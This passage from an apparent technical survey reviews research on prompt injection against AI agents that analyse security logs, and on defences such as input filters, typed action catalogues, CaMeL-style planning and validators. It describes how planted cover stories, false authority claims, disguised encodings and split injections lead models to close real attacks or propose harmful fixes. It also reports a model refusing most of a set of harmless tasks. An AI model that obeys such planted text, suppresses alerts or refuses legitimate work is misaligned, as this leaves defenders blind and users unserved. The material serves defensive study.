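In a separate experiment, Koutidis and colleagues tested a filter that screens text before it reaches the model. They built it with NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding controls to language models. The filter uses a language model to judge whether a log entry only describes an attack or contains instructions to the reader. The check is therefore not deterministic, and it can misjudge text in the same ways as the model it protects.

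The filter was tested on 200 hostile inputs and 1,000 ordinary log lines. It caught 94.5 per cent of the hostile inputs and wrongly blocked one ordinary line. Without the toolkit, the model recognised 25.0 per cent of the hostile inputs when asked to classify them. The toolkit raised the median time per request from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, largely because a request that passes needs three model calls in sequence: one to screen the input, one for the analysis and one to screen the reply.

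The hostile inputs came from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and HarmBench, three collections of prompts designed to make chatbots produce harmful material. Koutidis and colleagues placed them inside web requests and system logs, and disguised 50 of them, for example by encoding the text or swapping Latin letters for similar Cyrillic ones. A demand for harmful material still looks out of place in a log, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the filter would notice an ordinary-looking line, such as one that describes the beaconing on WS-0417 as an approved test.

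They also tried an ordinary-code filter that looks for the disguises themselves. It caught all 50 disguised inputs with no false alarms. This result was almost guaranteed, because they had designed the code to reverse the same four disguises they had used to create the inputs. Placing it in front of the full filter raised the combined detection rate only from 94.5 to 95.0 per cent.

A companion study, *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026), tested a similar pair of filters on 20 injections written for a SOC. The injections appeared in alerts about events such as cleared audit logs and changed user accounts. Six tried to trigger unauthorised actions, such as whitelisting the attacker's address. The pattern-based filter caught three of the 20 and the model-based filter caught 18. The model-based filter missed one injection that sought an unauthorised action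 and one that overrode the model's instructions. With so few cases, its true detection rate could plausibly lie between 70 and 97 per cent.

Gazani and colleagues also use a model to screen the replies, which includes checking that each one is valid JSON and names one of four permitted options. Ordinary code can do both checks without error and much faster, so a designer should use the model only for checks that code can't do.

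An input filter also gives intruders a new way to suppress a response. When the filter of Koutidis and colleagues blocks an alert, the main model never receives it, so an intruder could suppress an alert by deliberately adding an obvious injection to the log. Gazani and colleagues address this by raising a separate high-severity alert for each blocked input, which draws an analyst's attention to the attempt. A playbook with an input filter needs a similar rule, because the validator will never receive a request about the blocked alert.

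### Harmful requests in the correct format

The three studies show that a fixed format and a closed catalogue don't stop most bad requests. In Addington's test, the format check reduced violations on hostile logs only from 22 to 18 per cent. All 466 disputed actions in SOCpilot were in the catalogue, and so was the mistaken address block in the live exercise. The format is still necessary for code to compare a request with other records, but almost all the measured benefit came from rules that check information outside the request, such as who could have written the evidence or whether somebody has approved the action.

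Those rules worked on the errors their designers had anticipated. The zeros are weaker evidence than they appear, because the designers of each validator also designed its test. In SOCpilot, the violation rate after correction is close to zero largely because the study uses the same rules to correct the plans and to count the remaining violations. Errors that no rule covered, such as the missing credential resets and the drift from accounts to addresses, remained.

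None of the three studies measured how often a model's requests would pass every check and still disrupt innocent activity in a real SOC. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) gives a rough indication from a simulation in which a program isolated a user or machine whenever a model judged the activity malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8. The program took 16 actions a day, two of which disrupted harmless activity that resembled an attack, such as an engineer's work during an incident. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduced this to 1.3 out of 14, so the share of mistakes fell only from about 12 to 9 per cent. This supports the case for ignoring the model's own confidence and checking the evidence independently.

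Refusals can also do harm. In the PocketAgents trials, Barbieri and colleagues let accepted requests run on a test network under attack. Running the model's request contained the attack in 13 of 18 trials. In four others the model failed to produce a valid report, and in one it reported no confirmed malware. In each of these five trials, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six of its trials, while the smaller GPT-4o mini succeeded in two of six, so invalid reports may be rare with stronger models.

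Every trial included an attack, sometimes alongside harmless monitoring traffic, so the results don't measure how often the software would block an innocent connection in ordinary operation. No trial tested planted instructions. The results show that a strict validator needs a fallback. When it rejects a report during an active attack, the playbook should ask the model again or page an analyst at once.

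## Tests of attacks that produce valid requests

When a model's only output is a typed request, an attacker who can write to the logs cannot make it run a command. The attacker can still influence which request the model makes, or whether it makes one at all. Three outcomes would be harmful:

| Outcome | Example | Checks that might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| No request where one was due | Planted text passes off the beaconing on WS-0417 as maintenance | A timer or severity rule that starts with the alert |
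| A request against an innocent machine or account | A false trail leads to the payroll server | Asset tier, approval, provenance, limits on numbers |
| A request for the wrong measure | The model blocks an address when it should disable a stolen account | A comparison of the action with the type of alert, a test of the effect afterwards |

A missing request is harder to notice than a mistaken one. A mistaken isolation leaves an entry in the executor's log and probably leads the affected employee to call the help desk, and a wrong measure leaves a request that someone can compare with the alert. A missing request looks the same as the correct handling of a harmless alert, and most alerts are harmless. If five of a SOC's 1,000 daily alerts are real, a model that suppresses one of them closes 996 alerts instead of 995. The validator doesn't run when there is no request, and it can only refuse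 requests, not create missing ones.

A deceived model could also get past a badly written fallback. Suppose the playbook pages an analyst whenever a severe alert leads to no request. Roy and Singh's catalogue includes `MONITOR_ONLY`, so the model could request that and the playbook would treat the alert as handled. The fallback should treat a severe alert as handled only after a containment request or a person's decision.

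### Planted text that recommends inaction

Pandey and Bhujang measured this kind of suppression in May 2026 with gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model had to classify log entries, summarise them or recommend a response. They combined four kinds of planted text, four levels of defence and these three tasks into 48 conditions, each with 200 synthetic logs. Of each 200, 120 were malicious and carried planted text in one field that an outsider could fill.

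For recommendations, an attack succeeded if the model advised doing nothing or discouraged escalation. The strictest defence marked the log fields as untrusted data and limited the answer to one of three prepared sentences, so it is the closest equivalent to a typed request.

| Planted text | No defence | Fields marked as untrusted | Marked, suspicious phrases removed | Marked, output restricted |
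|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| False claim of authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Imitation of the log's own structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Order dressed up as encoded data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 21% | 13% | 9% | 8% |

The fall in the average from 21 to 8 per cent makes the restricted output look safer than it is. Two of the four kinds of text rarely worked even without a defence, and an attacker would use the other two. A false claim of authority still succeeded one time in five. Marking the fields accounts for more than half of the fall in the average.

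In the classification task without a defence, false claims of authority caused the model to label 68 per cent of malicious logs as benign. Marking the fields reduced this to 15 per cent, but restricting the output as well raised it to 33 per cent. The model never labelled a malicious log as benign when the planted text was a direct order or fake encoded data, so it could evidently recognise the attacks in the logs when the planted text did not mislead it.

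### Why a restricted output comes too late

The model reads the planted claim before it answers. If it accepts that an administrator approved the traffic, it can pick "benign" from a list as easily as it could write the word in a sentence. Restricting the output stops the model from passing on a command or the attacker's text, but the answer the attacker wants is still available because the list must include "benign" for harmless logs.

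This explains why the restriction doesn't undo the damage, but not why the attack success rate rose from 15 to 33 per cent. The increase is larger than the study's margin of error of seven to nine percentage points. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a binary choice makes a swayed model more likely to answer "benign", although the list they describe also includes "suspicious". Reducing a hedged answer to a single label may also remove the doubt it expressed. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it suggests that adding an "unsure" option to the form may not be enough.

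Summaries were easier to manipulate. Text that imitated the log's structure succeeded in 96 per cent of undefended cases and in 38 per cent with restricted output. Without a defence, the model left out the attack or played it down in these summaries, and almost never gave an explicit benign verdict. This is another reason for approvers to look at the original evidence.

These rates may not hold for other models. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simple simulator based on earlier research on prompt injection. It predicted that direct orders would suppress 92 per cent of malicious logs in undefended classification, but they suppressed none with the real model.

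### Cover stories and newer models

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tested Google's Gemini 4 and the cheaper Gemini 3.1 flash-lite on alerts from a simulated company. Each model returned a short form with a verdict, a confidence value and the events it relied on. A verdict of "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert.

Fixed instructions planted in the logs had almost no effect, causing flash-lite to close one case and Gemini 4 none. The study then used another model as an attacker, which wrote new text, received only the verdict and tried again. Without any planted text, flash-lite closed 19 of 46 attacks. The attacker got it to close 22 per cent of the remaining 27 on the first attempt and 56 per cent within eight. Gemini 4 closed four of 28 attacks without planted text. The attacker got it to close 17 per cent of the remaining 24 on the first attempt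 and no more in the next three.

The successful texts gave an innocent explanation for the activity, such as an authorised repair or a routine health check, and contained no instructions. The prompt told the model to treat every field as untrusted data, but this offers little protection against a false explanation because the model still has to judge whether the explanation is true. A real attacker wouldn't normally receive the model's verdict, but could guess it from whether the defenders cut off access.

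Silence is also common when nobody plants any text. In the same simulation, models that reviewed every alert left 12 to 17 of 39 detected attacks with no open alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested existing approaches on 1,247 alerts from a four-day attack scenario, and each missed at least 40.4 per cent of the attack-related alerts. The paper's own design challenges each proposed decision and adds a separate judge that can require more evidence. It missed 3.1 per cent of the attack-related alerts and escalated 18.4 per cent of all alerts, about 230. A playbook therefore needs a safeguard against silence even if its input filter catches every injection.

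### Planted fixes for operations agents

Some AI agents use much the same kinds of logs as a SOC to repair failing computer services. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tried to make such agents choose a harmful fix. They attacked from outside, without an account or any knowledge of how the agents worked.

The attack program found the pages and forms open to the public and sent them faulty requests, because applications often log an error together with the input that caused it. The input contained a plausible but false cause for the errors and a matching remedy. The errors also set off the alert that started the agent, which found the planted text while investigating.

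The attacker's remedies were to add a malicious source of software, to downgrade a program to a version with a known weakness, or to loosen a security setting. Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials with three applications, two agent designs and two models, and the agents proposed the attacker's remedy in about 90 per cent of them. The rate was 96 per cent for GPT-4o and 84 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1. Another model judged whether each proposed remedy matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked by hand.

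Ordinary prompt injections failed every time, even in the setting most favourable to the attacker, and the agent recognised about half of them as malicious. The false diagnosis seems to have worked because it offered the agent an easy way to complete its task. Agents also added true details to the diagnosis, such as the exact version of the web server. These details could make a bad remedy more convincing to the person asked to approve it.

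The researchers' defence, AIOpsShield, replaces text from outside users with neutral labels, such as a numbered username, before the agent reads the logs. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still recognise repetition. To find the log fields that contain this text, AIOpsShield sends a unique marker through every public input it can find during setup and records where the marker appears. None of the attacks succeeded when the researchers repeated them with this defence. The defence could still fail if the setup missed an input or if a log has no regular structure.

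Pasquini and colleagues expect their attacks to transfer to SOCs, but the defence may transfer less well because it relies on user input being of little use for diagnosing a faulty service. In a SOC, a malicious web address or command line may be the main evidence. A SOC could run detection rules on the original text and pass only the results to the model, but the model would then have no information about attacks the rules don't recognise.

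### Commands planted in cloud logs

Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, tested eight models as debugging agents that could call any cloud or shell command. The 42 test texts appeared in five kinds of cloud log: application logs, error reports, software build output, audit events and logs from short-lived cloud functions. Of these, 32 contained an attack and ten were harmless. Each model worked through every text five times, and the test software intercepted its commands without running them. The table gives the results for five of the models:

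| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command after harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The two Claude models, both from 2026, were the least likely to copy planted commands. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued dangerous commands of its own in about a fifth of the runs with hostile logs and in none with harmless logs. This suggests that the planted text affected which commands it issued, even though it never copied one. A validator that only searched requests for text copied from the logs would miss this influence. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often after harmless logs as after hostile ones, so the hostile text may not have caused them.

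Models that recognised an attack also did not always resist it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected an injection in 115 of its 160 runs with hostile logs, yet issued a dangerous command in 31. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed a suspicious web address from one planted command and then issued the rest, which would have changed a production setting. Gazani and colleagues' form has a field where the model can report an injection attempt. A playbook could escalate every request in which the model reports one, but it would still need to run all the usual checks on the others.

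Microsoft's commercial filter detected one of the 32 attacks and Google's detected none, although both recognised the same texts without the surrounding log format. Telling the models not to carry out fixes worked better, reducing the rate of planted commands to 30 per cent for Llama and below 2 per cent for every other model. Shah recommends restricting the agent's tools, requiring human approval for changes and using rules to sort commands by risk, but did not test these measures. A playbook that accepts only typed requests would combine all three.

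### Which attacks a closed catalogue would stop

None of these studies tested a closed catalogue of containment actions. The comparison below sets the attackers' goals against one such catalogue, that of Koutidis and colleagues, and assumes that people wrote its script templates in advance.

| Attacker's goal | Study | Result with the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Add a malicious software source | Pasquini and colleagues | Stopped |
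| Install an older, vulnerable version | Pasquini and colleagues | Stopped, unless a template can restore old versions |
| Loosen a security setting | Pasquini and colleagues | Stopped, unless a template can change settings |
| Download and run a program | Shah | Stopped |
| Grant extra cloud permissions | Shah | Stopped, though Addington's `MODIFY_ACL` might allow it |
| Send data to an outsider | Shah | No action for it, but the model could copy a secret into the `reason` field |
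| Have an attack treated as harmless | Pandey and Bhujang | Passes, because it needs no request |

The catalogue would have stopped nearly all the harmful fixes as written, but this result probably overstates its protection because the attackers wrote their texts for agents with far more freedom. An attacker who knew or guessed what the catalogue contains could plant a false cause whose obvious remedy is in it. For example, the attacker might blame failed payments on an address that belongs to the company's payment provider. A request to block that address would have the correct format, and the Tier-0 rule wouldn't apply to a machine outside the company. To reject it, the validator would need a list of outside services that are essential to the business.

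It is also unclear what a deceived model does when the catalogue doesn't include the remedy the attacker planted. It might choose the nearest listed action or make no request. Either could be harmful, and a test that counts only the forbidden commands the catalogue stopped would miss both.

### Requests against innocent targets

Koutidis and colleagues warn that an attacker can make an automated defence cause an outage. Direct tests of this are rarer than tests of suppression. Addington's experiment included only five false logs that implicated an internal machine. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them hostile. Creating false alarms was one of four goals, along with hiding an attack, extracting information and taking over the output. Attacks succeeded 83.4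 per cent of the time on average across the models. Filtering the input, strengthening the prompt and checking the output together reduced the success rate to 8.4 per cent.

They also split planted text across several log entries, and this attack succeeded 76.4 per cent of the time. Each entry may look harmless on its own, so a filter that checks entries one at a time can miss the message the model pieces together. A validator that fetches only the event cited in a request has a similar weakness, because text in other entries may have led the model to cite that event.

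Some attacks of this kind need no planted text. An outsider who knows the finance director's username can enter wrong passwords until the login server records fifty failures. The records are genuine and the account exists, so if the model asks to disable the account and policy accepts repeated failures as evidence, the attacker locks out the director without breaking in. A better rule would require a successful login from an unfamiliar device before the playbook disables an account, and would otherwise block the source of the attempts.

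Provenance checks help when the false trail depends on text that the attacker wrote, but only if the attacker can't forge the provenance too. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a single planted line defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The check trusted source information inside the text that a tool returned. Linking each result to the tool call that produced it fixed this flaw. In a playbook, the log store's own source label serves the same purpose as that link.

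### Alarms that do not depend on the model

A natural reply to the problem of silence is that ordinary detection rules can raise an alarm even if the model says nothing. One way to connect the two is to make closing an alert a typed request as well:

```
action:    close_alert
target:    alert-60117
evidence:  CHG-3120
```

If the playbook receives neither a containment request nor an acceptable closure within ten minutes, it pages an analyst. Pandey and Bhujang similarly advise against letting a model recommend inaction unless code can check the supporting evidence. The validator could confirm that the change ticket is approved and covers the machine. But many harmless alerts have no such ticket, so requiring one would send a lot of them to analysts. Reviewing a random 5 per cent of closed alerts would take less of the analysts' time, but it would find any given suppressed alert only one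 time in twenty.

The complete system in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* limits which alerts the model may close. Its detection software uses rules and measures of unusual behaviour to give each alert a risk score. Alerts that score at least 0.9 and certain rare and severe signals go to analysts without a model call. Across three simulated runs, the software detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those 127 reached analysts whatever the model decided.

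The other 25 attacks depended on Gemini 4, and all of them stayed visible. The model closed 109 alerts that contained signs of an attack, but every attack had another alert that remained open. An adaptive attacker tried to hide seven of the attacks and failed because each still had an open alert. In three new runs, however, Gemini 4 closed every alert for four attacks.

The software raised no alert for the remaining 82 attacks, so the model had nothing to review. The software detected 113 of 128 attacks (88 per cent) of the types used to tune its rules, but only 14 of 81 (17 per cent) of types added later. Independent alerts therefore help mainly with familiar types of attack when the model fails to report them. Letting the model search the raw logs might uncover some of the missed attacks, but there would still be no alert if planted text caused the model to ignore them.

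Decoys can cover part of this gap. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes a system that starts an investigation when someone touches a fake cloud resource. The alarm doesn't require a rule for the intruder's technique, because legitimate users have little reason to touch the decoy. The playbook should send the alarm to a person even if the model later judges the activity harmless. An intruder who uses a stolen password to go straight to the payroll files would not trigger the alarm.

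## Measured costs of letting the model only propose

A SOC that lets its model only fill in typed requests gives up some usefulness in exchange for safety. Running one model through the same incidents twice, once limited to a closed catalogue of requests and once free to use the response tools, would measure the loss most cleanly, but nobody appears to have published that experiment. The nearest evidence comes from office assistants that work under similar restrictions and from planners that respond to staged attacks.

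### Patterns for agents that read untrusted text

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to build an agent so that planted text can't trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so each pattern limits what the agent can do.

The simplest design is the action selector. A user writes a request, the model picks an action from a fixed list, and software carries it out without returning the result to the model. A customer service chatbot, for example, might only be able to send a link to the customer's last order or point to the password settings. Text planted in the order record can't mislead the model, because the model never reads the record.

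The playbook for WS-0417 resembles an action selector because the model picks `isolate_host` from a list. However, the model in a SOC works from logs that an attacker partly wrote, whereas the chatbot's request comes from the customer. A designer could restore the protection by giving the model only trusted fields, such as the detection rule's name and the device ID, but a table matching rule names to actions would then do the same job without a model.

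Under plan-then-execute, the model writes a fixed list of steps before it reads any untrusted data. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email a named address. Software then runs the plan. A calendar entry planted by an attacker could change the text of the email, but it couldn't change the recipient or add a step.

This is also awkward for incident response. A plan to search WS-0417's connections and then isolate it commits the SOC to isolation before anyone knows whether it is justified. A plan that leaves isolation out allows only investigation.

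In the dual-model pattern, a planner model receives the trusted instruction and can use tools, while a reader model handles the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the reader's answer in a variable, which the planner can pass on but can't read. For example, the planner could use the reader to find a suspicious process's number in a log, then pass the variable to `kill_process`. Text planted in the log never reaches the planner, but it can still lead the reader to return the wrong number.

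Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a version in which a separate model examines each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Applied to logs, this would hinder the injections Karanjai and colleagues tested, which were split across several entries. It would also prevent any of the models from detecting that WS-0417 connects every 60 seconds, because that pattern is visible only across entries.

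### CaMeL and planning before reading

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) extends the dual-model pattern. The planner uses only the trusted instruction to write a complete program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and sends untrusted text to the reader. It also labels each value with its sources and with who may see it, so that rules can, for example, stop private data from going to an outsider.

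For WS-0417, the program might look like this:

```
events  = search_logs(host="WS-0417", minutes=30)
verdict = reader("Is this malware beaconing?", events, yes_or_no)
if verdict == "yes":
    request("isolate_host", "WS-0417")
else:
    request("close_alert", "alert-60117")
```

A planted log line can persuade the model reading the logs to answer "no", though it can't add an outcome beyond "yes" and "no". Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* and don't count it as a failure of CaMeL's guarantee. A closed catalogue offers a similar guarantee, but CaMeL narrows the options further, to those in one program. Its planner has to foresee those options without seeing the logs.

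Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, summarise its original evaluation as showing much better security than simpler defences, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. That evaluation used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted instructions. The group's own tests in October 2026 found a larger loss. They ran 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about industrial equipment, on teams of agents in which one agent delegates work to others. Running CaMeL on each agent reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

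Most of the failures occurred because the program was fixed before any data came in. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can make another tool call, but an agent under CaMeL can follow only the branches its planner wrote. In other failures, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or time range, so it returned data for a similar one, and the program continued without checking the substitution. In a SOC, the same mistake could cause one machine to be isolated based on evidence from another, although a validator that compares device IDs would catch it.

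These tests ran without CaMeL's rules about data, so the losses come from the fixed program alone. A deployment that enforced such rules would probably also reject some legitimate actions.

The researchers measured the security benefit on an adapted version of AgentDojo, with 949 attack attempts for each model and setting:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
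|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so on this evidence alone the lost usefulness would be hard to justify. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against that conclusion because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model, and adaptive attackers in a large competition found weaknesses in every frontier model tested. The difference between fixed and adaptive text in the Gemini 4 tests also supports their warning.

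In the few attacks that got past CaMeL, one agent copied untrusted text into its instructions to a second agent, whose planner then treated the text as trusted. Passing untrusted values through a separate channel stopped these attacks but reduced task success on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average. A SOC that uses one model to summarise logs and another to write typed requests would have the same weak point.

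The study also reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks on the adapted benchmark. That count can't come from the runs without CaMeL, because the model completed 69 per cent of the tasks in those runs. The researchers suspect that the model associated the test environment with attacks. A SOC should check for similar refusals before it relies on a model, because SOC logs record many real attacks.

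### The price of a longer plan

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a later study of CaMeL-style agents that operate a computer's screen, also identifies tasks whose steps depend on the data as the main limit on usefulness. When the task doesn't describe the starting state, the planner has to prepare for exponentially more branches. An incident is an extreme case because the SOC is still trying to find out the starting state.

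Longer plans also cost more. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), standard planning cost about $0.33 per task and a more elaborate mode cost $0.59. For a SOC with 1,000 alerts a day, that would be about $330 to $590 a day if each alert were a task of similar size. Small local models would be cheaper, but in a 20-task pilot they tended to write short programs that often failed to run. This is a problem for organisations that want to keep their logs in-house.

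A failed plan can also waste the work done before the failure. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a SOC whose policy requires approval for every isolation. If a plan analyses an alert at length and then isolates the host without an approval step, CaMeL rejects it only at the last step. The paper's system checks the plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a diagram of possible states and uses a model checker, software that searches every path for a violation. If there is a violation, the planner receives the path that caused it and tries again.

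Because the whole plan is available in advance, this check can also cover requirements that a validator can't enforce by refusing single requests, such as closing every ticket the plan opens. However, the checker treats loops cautiously and may reject some safe plans. It also can't help a planner that failed to anticipate what the logs would contain.

### Office tasks and security incidents

An office instruction usually contains most of what the planner needs. "Send today's schedule to my boss John Doe" specifies the action and the recipient, and only the content has to come from untrusted data. An alert leaves open whether to act, on which machine, and how. Planning before reading the untrusted data would therefore probably hinder a SOC more than an office assistant.

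The 13 to 22 points that CaMeL lost are a poor estimate of the loss from typed requests. In the proposing design, the model reads the logs before it chooses an action, which avoids most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues observed but gives up the protection of planning first. The remaining losses come from actions missing from the catalogue and from good requests that the validator blocks, such as the 6 per cent of correct actions that Agent-Lock stopped.

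A failure also does more harm in a SOC. If an assistant can't send an email, the user can send it by hand a few minutes later, but if a playbook fails to isolate a machine, an intruder can use those minutes to reach other machines. A benchmark that counts completed tasks weights both failures equally.

### Rules with and without a small model

Even a model that causes no harm may add too little to be worth using. In an experiment by Huynh and colleagues, prepared texts outscored a small local model by 30 runs to 18. The surrounding software had to correct the model's output in all 30 runs, and the model added an average of 37.6 seconds to each analysis.

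That delay matters most when alerts arrive together. In a separate test, the system took 307 seconds to handle eight alerts with one model request at a time, and one request waited almost two minutes for its turn. At the same rate, a burst of 100 alerts would take more than an hour. Without the model or the firewall, the queue processed 100 alerts in 14 seconds. Faster hardware would shorten the wait, but a SOC should still start urgent containment by rule while the model is working.

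The objection also applies to typed requests. If each type of alert has only one sensible entry in the catalogue, a model that chooses the entry does the same job as a lookup table, but more slowly and with occasional mistakes.

The experiment is weak evidence for this conclusion, though. The model was very small, and the rules already covered every case. The automatic scoring tested whether the output conformed to preset rules, so prepared texts were almost certain to pass. The model also never selected an action, which is where a model would most likely be useful. In the PocketAgents trial, for example, GPT-5.2 identified the port to block.

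Huynh and colleagues recommend using rules by default and calling a model for unfamiliar alerts, scattered evidence or links between incidents. That seems sensible, but they didn't test any of those cases. The model would be most useful there, but the playbook's validator is also least likely to have a suitable rule for checking its requests.

### STAIR's one action at a time

Some of the losses from a closed catalogue disappear if the model receives the result of each request before making the next. *STAIR* tests a planner that works this way. The planner chooses from 33 response actions, and each request names a tool, its arguments and a reason. Software checks the arguments against the tool's declared format, runs the action and returns the output to the planner.

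Two additions help the planner keep track of a long incident. One is a graph of affected machines, files, attacks and responses, which the software updates after every action. The other is a fixed order of priorities, from containment to restoring services. If new evidence shows that an earlier goal is no longer met, the planner returns to it.

The researchers tested STAIR on 14 staged attacks that they had kept out of its development, with ten runs of each. They combined four results, each between 0 and 1, into a score:

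score = 0.40 × recovery + 0.30 × attack suppression + 0.15 × actions executed + 0.15 × service continuity

| System | Score | Recovery | Attack suppression | Actions executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAIR | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Claude Code with the same model | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| STAIR without its three main components | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.83 |

Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, ran here on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same model that STAIR uses. Responding to one attack, Claude Code deleted a file the intruder had left but didn't close the upload route, so the file came back when the researchers repeated the attack. The deletion was correct and ran successfully, and it would have passed a validator that checked only that action. STAIR's graph still showed the upload route as unresolved, so its planner then dealt with it.

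All the systems in the table used the same response tools. The comparison shows that a catalogue can support good results across a range of attacks, and that memory and planning made a large difference with the same set of actions. It doesn't show how much the catalogue limited the systems, because none of them had free use of a command line.

The third component, besides the graph and the staged planning, was a store of past actions labelled by their effects. Without it, the score fell to 0.83 and the measure of damage to legitimate services rose from zero to 0.30. The researchers built the store from 30 training cases, using checks they had written for each incident. A SOC would have to collect and label its own incidents, and a wrong label could lead the planner to repeat a harmful action.

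STAIR also did better in a simulated company network where attacks continued during the response. Over 50 paired runs, it reduced the penalties for attacks and disruption by 37 per cent compared with no defence, while Claude Code reduced them by 11 per cent. Each defending agent could make at most 25 decisions per run.

STAIR checked the format of each request but left policy approvals to future deployments, so the tests did not measure how much time a stricter playbook would add. STAIR averaged about 19 steps per staged attack. If six of those steps needed approval and each decision took ten minutes, approvals would add an hour. The planner also receives tool output after every step, which gives an attacker repeated chances to plant text, and the study reports no test of that.

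Some of its actions are also broader than their names suggest. In one example, the planner responds to an attack on a website's search page with `deploy_web_access_control`, which takes a list of text patterns to block. An overly general pattern would block ordinary visitors, so the validator would need to test each pattern on harmless searches first.

### Putting free-text plans into a catalogue

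Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025) place no restrictions on the form of an action in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*. Their 14-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on 68,000 incidents and their responses, writes three candidate actions at each step and predicts the rest of the recovery for each one. The software selects the action with the shortest predicted recovery.

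On logs from 25 published incidents, this method needed an average of 13.5 steps to recover, with unnecessary steps counted double. Gemini 2.5, the next best model, needed 16.2. Without looking ahead to compare candidates, the method needed 20.9, about seven more. Unlike STAIR, the planner only predicts what an action will do and never observes the result. The researchers scored the plans against reference responses without running them.

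Nothing in this procedure requires free text. A model could write three typed requests, predict what would follow each and submit the best one. The harder question is whether a catalogue could contain the actions. Their reference plan for a server infected with ransomware gives some idea:

| Step in the reference plan | Equivalent in a playbook |
|---|---|
| Unplug the server and block the attacker's address | `isolate_host`, then `block_ip` |
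| Search network traffic for other infected machines | A read-only query |
| Copy the server's disk as evidence | `collect_forensics` |
| Wipe the disk | A new action that needs approval and a completed copy |
| Replace Windows XP on all servers | A project for the IT department |
| Restore the data from a backup | `restore_host`, with approval |

In this example, at least, the urgent steps at the top translate easily into catalogue actions. Replacing an operating system across the company doesn't, but it takes weeks anyway, so having a person arrange it adds little delay.

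The STAIR researchers made such a translation when they included this planner in their comparison. They used a second model to convert its written actions into calls to their 33 tools and counted any action that didn't fit as a failure. The planner's actions ran successfully 77 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for STAIR, and its overall score was 0.54. They attribute the low score to the planner's inability to revise its plan after seeing a result. Some of the loss may also come from the translation or from their reconstruction of a rival method.

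A later version by the same team does collect feedback when the model seems unsure. In Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, the model predicts how long recovery would take after each of *N* candidate actions. The software then calculates how closely the predictions agree:

agreement = exp(−β × average squared distance from the mean prediction)

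Suppose that β is 0.1 and the agreement threshold is 0.7. If the predictions are 5, 5 and 6 steps, agreement is about 0.98, and the software selects the action with the shortest prediction. If they are 4, 5 and 9 steps, agreement falls to about 0.63, and the software selects no action. Instead, it tests the leading candidate in a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network, and gives the model the result before the next attempt. The team reports recovery times up to 30 per cent shorter than those of frontier models.

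A playbook could use the same test to decide when to page an analyst before the model submits any request. Operators can set the threshold from past mistakes to limit how many similar ones get through, but that limit is guaranteed only if future cases resemble past ones. An attacker can break this assumption by choosing what goes into the logs. If a planted cover story convinces the model that WS-0417 is running an approved test, all its candidates may rest on the same false belief, and their predictions could agree almost perfectly.

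## Playbooks and automated containment in working security teams

STAIR and competing systems used response tools that researchers had set up for the experiment. A working SOC may have playbooks that several people wrote over the years, some of them for products it has since replaced. Two studies give some idea of what playbooks contain and of analysts' experience with the software that runs them. Neither study used a language model in the response, so they are evidence only about the playbook half of the design.

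### What organisations put in their playbooks

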